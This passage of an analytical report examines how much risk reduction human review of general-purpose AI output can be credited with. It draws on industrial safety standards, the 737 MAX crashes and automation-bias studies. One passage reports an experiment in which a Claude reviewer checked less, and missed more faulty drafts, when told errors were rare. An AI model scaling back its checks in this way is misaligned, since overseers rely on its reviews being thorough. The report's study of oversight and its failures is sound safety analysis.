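*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how companies go wrong when estimating operator reliability. Their analysts often work at a desk without finding out how operators do the job. Chambers, an engineer who assessed the fuel depots' studies for HSE, also warns that the search for a number can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent operators' mistakes. After Buncefield, the depots kept their operators and alarms but added an electromechanical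 safeguard as the final layer.

### Machines, weapons and medical devices

Most other standards don't require a miss rate. Engineers using the risk graph in IEC 61508 choose between two values for the possibility of avoiding the danger, and the better value typically lowers the required SIL by one. The standard's example calibration allows the better value only if something alerts the operator that the safety system has failed, there is a separate way to shut the process down or get everybody out, and the time available exceeds an hour or is definitely sufficient for what the operator has to do.

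ISO 13849, a standard for the controls of machines such as presses and saws, has a similar choice. Engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. These ratings set the required performance level, from "a" to "e", the strictest. Engineers may rate a hazard as avoidable if a person has a realistic chance of getting out of the way, considering how fast the danger appears and whether trained people run the machine. If the other two ratings are at their worst, rating the hazard as avoidable lowers the required level from "e" to "d", which lets the control fail dangerously up to ten times as often.

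The US Department of Defense uses MIL-STD-882E for weapons and other military systems. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, quotes its reasoning on software: engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software in the way they do for hardware. They look instead at how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has. The two together give an index from 1 to 5 that sets how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software:

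| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software is autonomous if no person or other system can reliably detect a problem and intervene before a mishap. It is semi-autonomous if an independent safeguard has time to intervene, or if it displays information that requires an operator to take an immediate, predetermined action. For a critical mishap, such as one that causes a permanent partial disability, the extra time moves the index from 1 to 2, so engineers no longer have to analyse the code. For a mishap that could kill, the extra time leaves the index at 1.

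The index for a potentially fatal mishap falls to 2 only in the third category. In that category, a person or another system must complete the command the software issues, and redundant, independent safeguards must cover each hazard. An AI agent that waits for a user to approve its commands meets the first condition, but a user clicking "allow" would not be enough to meet the second.

IEC 62304 sorts medical software into classes, from A for software that poses no unacceptable risk to C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Class C software needs a detailed design for every unit, which class A software does not. The original 2006 standard let a manufacturer lower the class by one step if a hardware safeguard reduced the risk. A 2015 amendment extended this to any measure outside the software, including procedures that healthcare staff follow. A hospital's rule that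 a pharmacist must check every dose could therefore help lower the class of the program that calculates doses, if the manufacturer can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so it has to rely on the pharmacist and any other outside safeguards to show this.

Written warnings receive much less credit. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer must first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as alarms or automatic cut-offs. Information and training for users come last. Under an annex to the 2012 European edition, manufacturers were not to claim any additional risk reduction from information given to users. By this ranking, a notice to check a chatbot's answers is the least valuable kind of control.

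### The pilots of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could tilt the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this reading.

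*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS acted when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise that the stabiliser was moving from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. They would pull back on the column and immediately use the switches on the control wheel to reset the stabiliser. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

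Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them on all its models. It therefore rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Under the usual targets for airliners, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Without any pilot response, a runaway to the limit could have destroyed the aircraft, so assuming a response raised the allowed failure rate by a factor of up to 10,000. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause a crash.

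Boeing tested pilots' response in a flight simulator, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that might cause this. The pilots in the test saw the wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and had the nose drop. In the real failures, the bad sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

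The NTSB describes three flights on which crews faced the failure. The first crew, on a Lion Air 737 in October 2018, noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and switched off its motor. The problem returned when the captain switched the motor back on, so they switched it off again and trimmed by hand until they landed. A different crew flew the same aircraft from Jakarta on its next flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully corrected all but the last few. All 189 people on board died.

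Those pilots did much of what Boeing had assumed they would, repeatedly resetting the stabiliser. They never used the procedure that would have ended the problem, perhaps because the movement did not look like a continuous runaway. MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds at a time and started again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so a single sensor fault meant they had to correct it many times. A crew with a 95% chance of fully countering each movement would counter 20 in a row only about 36% of the time.

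After the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of the fault and told pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Four months later, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS acted once more. All 157 people on board died.

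One of the three crews landed safely. Three flights are too few to give a miss rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a credit in the thousands. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It also noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found that the methods for judging human error in safety assessments were not very satisfactory.

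The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner makers to reassess every case in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the accompanying alerts. It asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and to write those methods into its rules. It also called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

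The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed it. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress required new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help crews set priorities, although it later exempted the remaining 737 MAX models provided Boeing made other improvements.

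Most of the repair was to the aircraft. Pilots still have to respond if the software moves it by mistake, but this is now much less likely, and the movement would be limited and happen only once. This is closer to how process engineers treat an operator, who is credited with a tenfold risk reduction for responding to one alarm, given enough time and regular practice. The machinery and military standards also give limited credit, usually one step for a person who can get clear or intervene in time. In each of these industries, engineers can describe in advance what the person will see and must do. Someone asked to check whatever a general-purpose model produces is not told what they will see or what to do about it.

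## Which person is credited, and what the credit assumes

Engineers know whose response they are counting on in a car, a cockpit or a control room, but with general-purpose AI, "a human checks the output" can refer to at least four people, who act at different times and fail in different ways.

### Four roles

The user asks a model for something and can disregard what comes back. The reviewer acts before an output takes effect, and the supervisor while the system runs. The organisation looks at records, samples or complaints afterwards and can correct the system or withdraw it. The roles are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing:

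| Role | If the person does nothing | How the person fails |
|---|---|---|
| User | The output usually has no effect | Acts on a bad output |
| Reviewer | The output or action waits | Approves something harmful |
| Supervisor | The system carries on | Notices too late, or not at all |
| Organisation | The same error can recur | Misses the pattern in the records |

Work stops when a reviewer is absent but continues unchecked when a supervisor is. A small software change can turn one role into the other. If an approval prompt accepts the action automatically after 30 seconds, the person answering it has become a supervisor, whatever the company calls them. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes the same position in cars that steer and set their own speed while a driver watches. Safety there depends on the driver being able to intervene effectively when necessary, which Koopman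 calls "easier said than done".

The organisation usually acts too late to prevent the first harm. Suppose a model has a fault that produces one harmful output a week, and the company audits the records every three months. The audit can stop the fault after about 13 harmful outputs, compared with 52 in a year without audits. That reduction is worthwhile, but it cannot prevent a death caused by the first output. Some harms occur long enough after the output for a later check to prevent them, and such a check can count as a protection layer. For example, if a bank can reverse a duplicate payment within five days, a check on the third day still prevents the loss.

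Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the people who use an AI system for a task from those who oversee the task. In their hospital example, a radiologist uses a tool that flags bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. They stress that one person can hold more than one of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a wrong finding and reports the pattern of errors is both user and overseer. That person should still count only once toward a risk-reduction credit, because fatigue that makes them miss the bleeding as a user will also make them miss it as an overseer.

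Companies also place people beside AI systems for reasons other than catching errors. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists nine purposes for a "human in the loop", taken from earlier research, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, slowing a process down, providing accountability and being a "warm body". Khlaaf warns that vagueness about the person's role hides the risks of relying on them.

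### Blame without control

A person can be accountable for a system but have little power over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and the technology appears faultless.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

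Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed.

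When a company credits a reviewer with reducing risk, it records that the reviewer will catch errors. Any error that gets through can then look like the reviewer's failure, even if nobody could have been expected to see it.

Blame and control sometimes overlap. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her and Uber had disabled a function that might have braked. The safety driver, who was looking down shortly before the crash, might also have prevented it. In other cases, a person has neither blame nor control. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians escaped blame, and Elish thinks it mattered that the accidents became public only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

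The blame a person gets is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they can prevent. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that an accountable person needs both room to decide and a reason to fear punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack room to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), on AI agents that pass tasks to one another, warns against adding human experts to the chain merely to absorb liability. Paperwork is also poor evidence because, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), inspection schedules and written agendas can turn into "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does.

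Accountability can affect how well a person checks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention but also feel more stress. People who have to file a report each time they override the system may let a wrong output stand. A company would have to measure which effect is stronger among its own staff.

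### Five premises

An argument for crediting a person has to show what that person can do. It needs five premises:

1. Someone is present who wants to prevent the harm.
2. That person can recognise the error.
3. They have the time and the means to act.
4. They do not tend to fail on the same occasions as the model.
5. They keep performing as the volume of output grows.

Presence, recognition and action form a chain, so the catch rate is

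*c* = *p* × *r* × *a*

Here *p* is the probability that a suitable person is present when an error occurs, *r* is the probability that a person who is present recognises it, and *a* is the probability that a person who recognises it acts effectively and in time. If all three are 0.95, the catch rate (*p* × *r* × *a*) is 0.857 and the risk reduction factor is seven. A factor of ten, the usual credit for a plant operator, would require each probability to be about 0.965. If people recognise only half of the errors, the factor cannot exceed two, however quickly they act.

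The premises about independence and volume determine which numbers belong in the formula. The value of *r* has to reflect the errors this particular model makes, which may be the ones people find plausible, and it has to hold for the five-hundredth output of the day. If a company measures *r* with a few obvious mistakes and fresh reviewers, the result applies to a different task.

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

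| Condition | What it means | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | Time and means to act |
| Epistemic access | They know enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Recognising the error |
| Self-control | They can choose a course of action and follow it through | Being present, and keeping it up |
| Fitting intentions | They want to reduce the risk | Wanting to prevent the harm |

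How much causal power a person needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need the power to overrule the software's recommendation. Self-control, in the sense used here, includes the ability to stay attentive. Someone overseeing a fleet of driverless cars lacks it if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even if they are sitting at the desk.

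Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, the operators at Three Mile Island took the blame but were not fully responsible, because they lacked the knowledge they needed.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a continuum and deliberately leave open how much of it a given use requires, but a credit has to be a number. Their four conditions also don't cover independence. A pharmacist could meet all four and still approve a wrong dose because the pharmacist and the model both learned it from the same outdated reference book.

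Gaube and colleagues divide recognizing an error into three steps: the signs of the error must be available, the person must notice them, and the person must interpret them correctly. A reviewer who sees only a finished summary, without the document behind it, fails at the first step, and training cannot fix that. They also distinguish a person's ability to intervene, which includes authority and skill, from whether an intervention is feasible at the time.

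### Five hard cases

**A patient reading a chatbot's advice.** A patient describes a stomach pain, and the chatbot replies that it is probably indigestion and there is no need to see a doctor. The patient is present, wants to stay well and can disregard the answer. But people ask such questions because they lack the knowledge to judge the reply, so the step most likely to fail is recognizing bad advice. Disregarding the answer may not be enough either, because if the pain is appendicitis, a patient who ignores the chatbot and does nothing is as badly off as one who believes it. To avoid the harm, the patient has to see a doctor despite being told there is no need. An assessor might credit a doctor reading the same reply with reducing the risk, but not the patient.

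**A lawyer filing a drafted brief.** The lawyer is both user and reviewer and, of the five people, has the strongest claim to a credit. The brief has no effect until the lawyer files it, and the lawyer can look up every case it cites. A lawyer who looks up the citations can easily catch a case that does not exist. A missing precedent is harder to notice because nothing in the brief shows that it is missing, and finding it may mean redoing the research. A single figure for "lawyer review" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these errors. The lawyer is accountable for both, but we can't infer from this how often lawyers look up the citations.

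**A developer approving a command.** A coding agent asks permission to run a command and waits for the developer's answer. Refusing may hold up the project, but it is a real choice. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an unattractive option from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. The developer may still not recognize what they are approving, because one short line can start a long script they have never read, and it may be the fortieth request of the morning.

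A user may want the harm, as when someone asks a model for help with a letter to defraud pensioners. This user is present, understands the output and has plenty of time, so they meet every condition except fitting intentions. Their control makes the fraud more likely to succeed, because they can correct the model's mistakes until the letter works. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a racist overseer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

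Such users also weaken the credit for everybody else. If they account for a share *q* of the harmful outputs and honest users miss a share *m*, the overall miss rate is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*

With *m* at 0.1 and *q* at 5%, the miss rate is 0.145 and the risk reduction factor falls from 10 to 6.9. For outputs that hardly anyone wants except to do harm, such as instructions for a nerve agent, *q* is close to one and users provide almost no risk reduction.

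Car safety offers little help here. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and abuse as use by a driver who could not handle the driving if needed. Neither definition singles out a driver who intends to crash. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, lists the question of who or what prevents misuse as an open challenge for autonomous systems.

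Some people affected by a model's output never see it. Suppose a landlord has a model summarise applicants' references, and the summary confuses one applicant with somebody else. The applicant cannot see the summary or change it, whereas a pedestrian, whose reactions can be counted in a controllability rating, can see the car coming and step back. The landlord might notice the mistake, but any credit would then be for the landlord's control, and the landlord loses little by the error and so has less reason than the applicant to look for it. If the applicant later complains, the organisation may be able to protect the next applicant.

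The last two cases have no control to credit, so any protection has to come from the model or from somebody else, such as staff who watch for fraud.

### No fixed situation and no known population

Car makers can estimate what percentage of drivers could control a hazard because they specify the situation first. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation, meaning a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life. The standard's volume on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), puts situation analysis before the classification of hazardous events. Ellims and Monkhouse quote its requirement that engineers estimate controllability separately for each hazardous event, with a defined rationale. Car makers also know the population of drivers, because drivers usually need a licence.

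A general-purpose model has no list of situations in which it will be used and no known population of users. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model created without explicit consideration of the final system it will be part of. The same model may answer questions about drug doses, roof beams and divorce, and its users need no licence.

The risk reduction factor depends on the mix of people who read the model's output. Suppose that nurses catch 90% of a model's dosage errors and patients catch 20%. If nine errors in ten reach nurses and the rest reach patients, readers catch 83% overall, a risk reduction factor of 5.9. If nine in ten reach patients instead, readers catch 27%, and the factor is 1.4. A developer seldom knows the mix, and it can shift in a week if a newspaper recommends the model to patients.

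The mix of uses also changes when companies give a model new tools or permissions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) attributes the difficulty of anticipating major risks to the capabilities of the most advanced models, their generality and how deeply organisations now depend on them.

ISO 26262 also fits language models poorly because it covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and does not address normal performance. A language model that gives a wrong answer is usually running as its developer built it. In a car, such errors would fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers functions that can be unsafe while working as intended.

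As a remedy, Khlaaf proposes borrowing from self-driving cars the operational design domain, a description of the conditions a system is designed for. Engineers would assess the risks of each intended use of a model separately, specifying the field, the users and the people the output affects, among other things. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting that a simpler, purpose-built model may be the logical choice for many safety-critical uses.

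That conclusion is stronger than a credit requires. A hospital can list its own uses of a model without listing every other use. It could claim a credit only for nurses on one ward checking doses of 30 named medicines. Shinde and colleagues propose a rule for driverless vehicles that would also suit this credit. They accept a success rate as complete evidence only if the company also reports the operating conditions, what it counted as a failure, the sample size and the lower end of the confidence interval.

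### Whose credit is it?

If a credit depends on the setting, the company that makes the model is poorly placed to claim it. McDermid and colleagues call work on a model's general abilities "upstream safety" and work on a system in its context of use "downstream safety". They sketch a complete safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) with one argument about the general-purpose model, based mainly on testing and built-in safeguards, and another about the system around it. They place human oversight in the argument about the system, along with redundancy and monitoring.

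This makes sense because the deployer chooses the reviewers, trains them, sets their workload and can see their results. Habli and colleagues mention organisations whose staff do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system. A model developer can't see or fix that problem. Gaube and colleagues found another problem in a hiring example with two official overseers, where each could leave the responsibility to the other.

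The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* states, for self-driving vehicles, that if safety requires a particular behaviour from an operator, it is crucial to determine whether that person will be able to behave that way. A provider that assumes a careful reader takes on the same obligation, but cannot meet it for readers it knows nothing about.

ISO 26262 lets a supplier in a similar position develop a "safety element out of context", a component analysed before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately or sit on the rear axle, and covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

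Conditional claims can also lead to double counting. Suppose a provider reports one harmful answer in 1,000, assuming that readers catch nine out of ten. The model itself then produces one in 100. A deployer who overlooks the assumption and has a reviewer who also catches nine out of ten will expect one harmful answer in 10,000, but the true rate is one in 1,000. A provider can avoid this by reporting the model's error rate before any human check.

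The deployer needs this information because reviewers cannot look for errors nobody has described to them. McDermid and colleagues suggest that providers could identify general classes of deviation (ways a model departs from what its makers intended), and deployers would then interpret these for their own setting. A hospital might turn "invents sources" into "cites a dosing guideline that does not exist" and test whether its pharmacists notice. If the provider updates the model, the errors may change, and the hospital would have to test its pharmacists again.

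Providers can claim a credit for people they manage. A company that employs staff to investigate suspicious accounts chooses and trains those staff, and can plant test cases to measure how many they find. This kind of credit could also cover users who intend harm.

Human oversight is hardest to credit when there is no separate deployer. McDermid and colleagues note that people can apply a general-purpose model directly to many tasks, and propose that national AI regulators concentrate on these uses. When a patient opens a chatbot at home, the provider is the only organisation involved. It could test whether people like its users notice errors in a defined set of answers, such as those about common medicines, and claim credit for oversight of those answers. For everything else people ask, it would have to give users no credit and achieve the whole risk reduction through the model and its own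 staff.

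## Whether people notice wrong output

A doctor can prevent harm from a model's wrong diagnosis only by recognising that it is wrong. Psychologists studied how people check automated advice long before language models existed, first in aviation and later in medicine. They call the main problem automation bias, in which people follow an automated recommendation, or miss what it omits, because they don't check enough.

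*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. If a model summarises a patient's notes, a nurse who gives a dose that the model invented makes an error of commission, and a nurse who never asks about a penicillin allergy because the summary left it out makes an error of omission.

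Complacency is a related problem, in which a person trusts a system enough to stop watching it closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed both problems to how people divide their limited attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to think about, so a nurse is a weaker safeguard with six patients than with one.

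Researchers often measure automation bias by asking people for an answer, showing them the system's advice and letting them change their minds. They then count how often someone gives up a right answer for the system's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6% to 11% from an older review of several medical fields. Low rates like these can mislead, because a rate measured over all consultations includes the many in which the advice was good. If a system gives bad advice one time in five, a rate of 7% means people gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the advice was bad.

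### Why rare errors slip through

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates low sensitivity from a high threshold as reasons a reviewer might miss an error. In this theory, each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some look plausible, and some right outputs look odd. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious an output has to seem before the reviewer objects. Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, and only greater sensitivity reduces both.

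People need more evidence before reporting that they have found something when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding in research on visual search, such as looking for tumours in scans or weapons in luggage. Searchers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell a target from other objects, hardly changes, but they may stop searching sooner.

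*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the results of a well-known laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If reviewers treated a model's errors in the same way, the figures would work out like this:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of errors missed | Risk reduction factor | Errors that get through, per 10,000 outputs |
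|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 14 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 6.3 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 3.3 | 30 |

The better model still leaves fewer errors overall, but the reviewer contributes less, so a credit based on the old model no longer holds. Suppose a company measures its reviewers when a tenth of the outputs are wrong and finds that they miss 16% of the errors. It then switches to a model that is wrong one time in a hundred. Based on the old miss rate, the company would expect 16 errors per 10,000 outputs to get through, but 30 would.

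Raising the threshold can even be sensible. If the suspicion that outputs arouse follows a normal distribution for right and wrong outputs alike, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

*t* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)]

Here *t* is measured from the average correct output, *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss. As *p* shrinks, the threshold rises. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 2.5 who treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm should miss 1.5% of errors when half of the outputs are wrong, 10% when a tenth are wrong and 37% when one in a hundred is wrong. The risk reduction factor falls from 67 to 2.7, even though the calculation assumes that the reviewer never gets tired or bored.

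The effect also appears in real work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a study that added extra mammograms to the daily workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, where cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed more cancers than radiologists from the same practice did when reading a set in which cancer was common.

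Asking several people instead of one does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments with people who label images to train AI systems. As targets became rarer, individuals missed a larger share of them, and so did groups that voted. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. When individuals miss more than half, majority voting raises the miss rate further. If each of three people independently misses 55% of targets, the majority misses about 57%.

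Whether reviewers of AI output would behave like people searching images depends partly on what they learn about their own results. According to Caruso and colleagues, the tendency to miss rare targets is usually stronger when people hear after each decision whether they were right, because they learn from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers that targets are rare. In studies of spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people who received no feedback did not become reliably more reluctant to report a target. Lawyers and doctors who check a model's drafts rarely find out whether they judged each one correctly, which might protect them, but they may still conclude from months without complaints that errors are rare.

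Checking text also takes effort that checking a photograph may not. A reader can see at a glance that a paragraph is fluent, but may have to open another document to find out whether it is true. As a model becomes more accurate, each check is less likely to find an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can therefore rise, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which a company has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as its AI improves.

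The role of effort is easy to see in AI reviewers, because software can count every check they make. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts by a smaller model and could look up as many as nine figures, enough to cover every line. It caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so all the extra misses came from checks it had not made. The experiment does not directly show how people behave, but a person who believes that drafts are nearly always right has the same reason to stop checking.

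### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine, where experts can agree on the right answer and physicians have some chance of knowing it. Later studies followed the pattern of an experiment from before the spread of language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only 20% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced rated 46% correctly. When it was right, each group rated around 80% correctly.

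*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

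Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, they got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so, so some of the physicians who avoided the errors may never have seen them.

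The effect need not take the form of outright acceptance. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a break of two weeks, with the estimates of an image-analysis AI. The experts did better with the AI overall, but wrong AI estimates overturned correct human ones at a rate of about 7%. To see how far advice pulls people, researchers in this field calculate its weight as

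*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI say 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own. Averaging like this is reasonable when both estimates are equally good and independent, but it means that a confident error moves the result even when nobody accepts it whole. Time pressure did not make the overturned estimates more frequent. It did make them worse, because the experts leaned further towards the AI.

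*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations help readers tell good answers from bad ones, using a language model that looks up medical sources and links them to its answers. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, were all in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 did better with the model.

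In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of them the physician switched to a wrong answer. Physicians switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source backed the model, and in two of the 25 where they saw no support. When they had been wrong, the same physicians were also much more willing to accept the model's help if its sources looked good. They were using the citations to test the answer, which usually works but failed when a source seemed to support something false.

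Explanations also do not reliably help people notice wrong output. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when pictures showed what the AI had relied on.

### From a miss rate to a risk reduction factor

The results from Chanda and colleagues can be restated in safety engineering terms. A demand is a decision in which the model's answer is wrong, and a miss is a demand that ends with a wrong answer. The physician started out right in 48 demands. The paper's counts imply another 44 in which the physician was also wrong at first, and all 44 were misses.

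| Physician's position when the model was wrong | Demands | Misses | Miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first, saw no supporting source | 25 | 2 | 8% | 12.5 |
| Right at first, saw a supporting source | 23 | 15 | 65% | 1.5 |
| Wrong at first | 44 | 44 | 100% | 1 |
| All | 92 | 61 | 66% | 1.5 |

The factor of 12.5, which is higher than the ten usually credited to a plant operator, applies only to physicians who already knew the answer and distrusted the sources, and it is based on 25 decisions. The lower end of the researchers' confidence interval for that group gives a factor of about 4.8. For all the physicians whose initial answer was right, the factor is 2.8, with a range of about 2 to 4.6.

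The 44 cases in the third row mostly reflect gaps in physicians' knowledge, so it would be unfair to blame them on automation bias. They still belong in the calculation because the credit is for harm prevented, and a physician who does not know the right answer cannot prevent the harm by being sceptical.

A reviewer can also add risk by rejecting correct output. This corresponds to the new risk, δR(c), in Fowler's formula for what a safety function achieves. In 736 decisions, the model alone was wrong 92 times, the physicians alone 215 times, and the physicians with the model's help 128 times. With that help, the physicians corrected 31 of the model's errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 decisions where the model was right. On these questions, a hospital would have had fewer wrong answers by using the model's answer every time.

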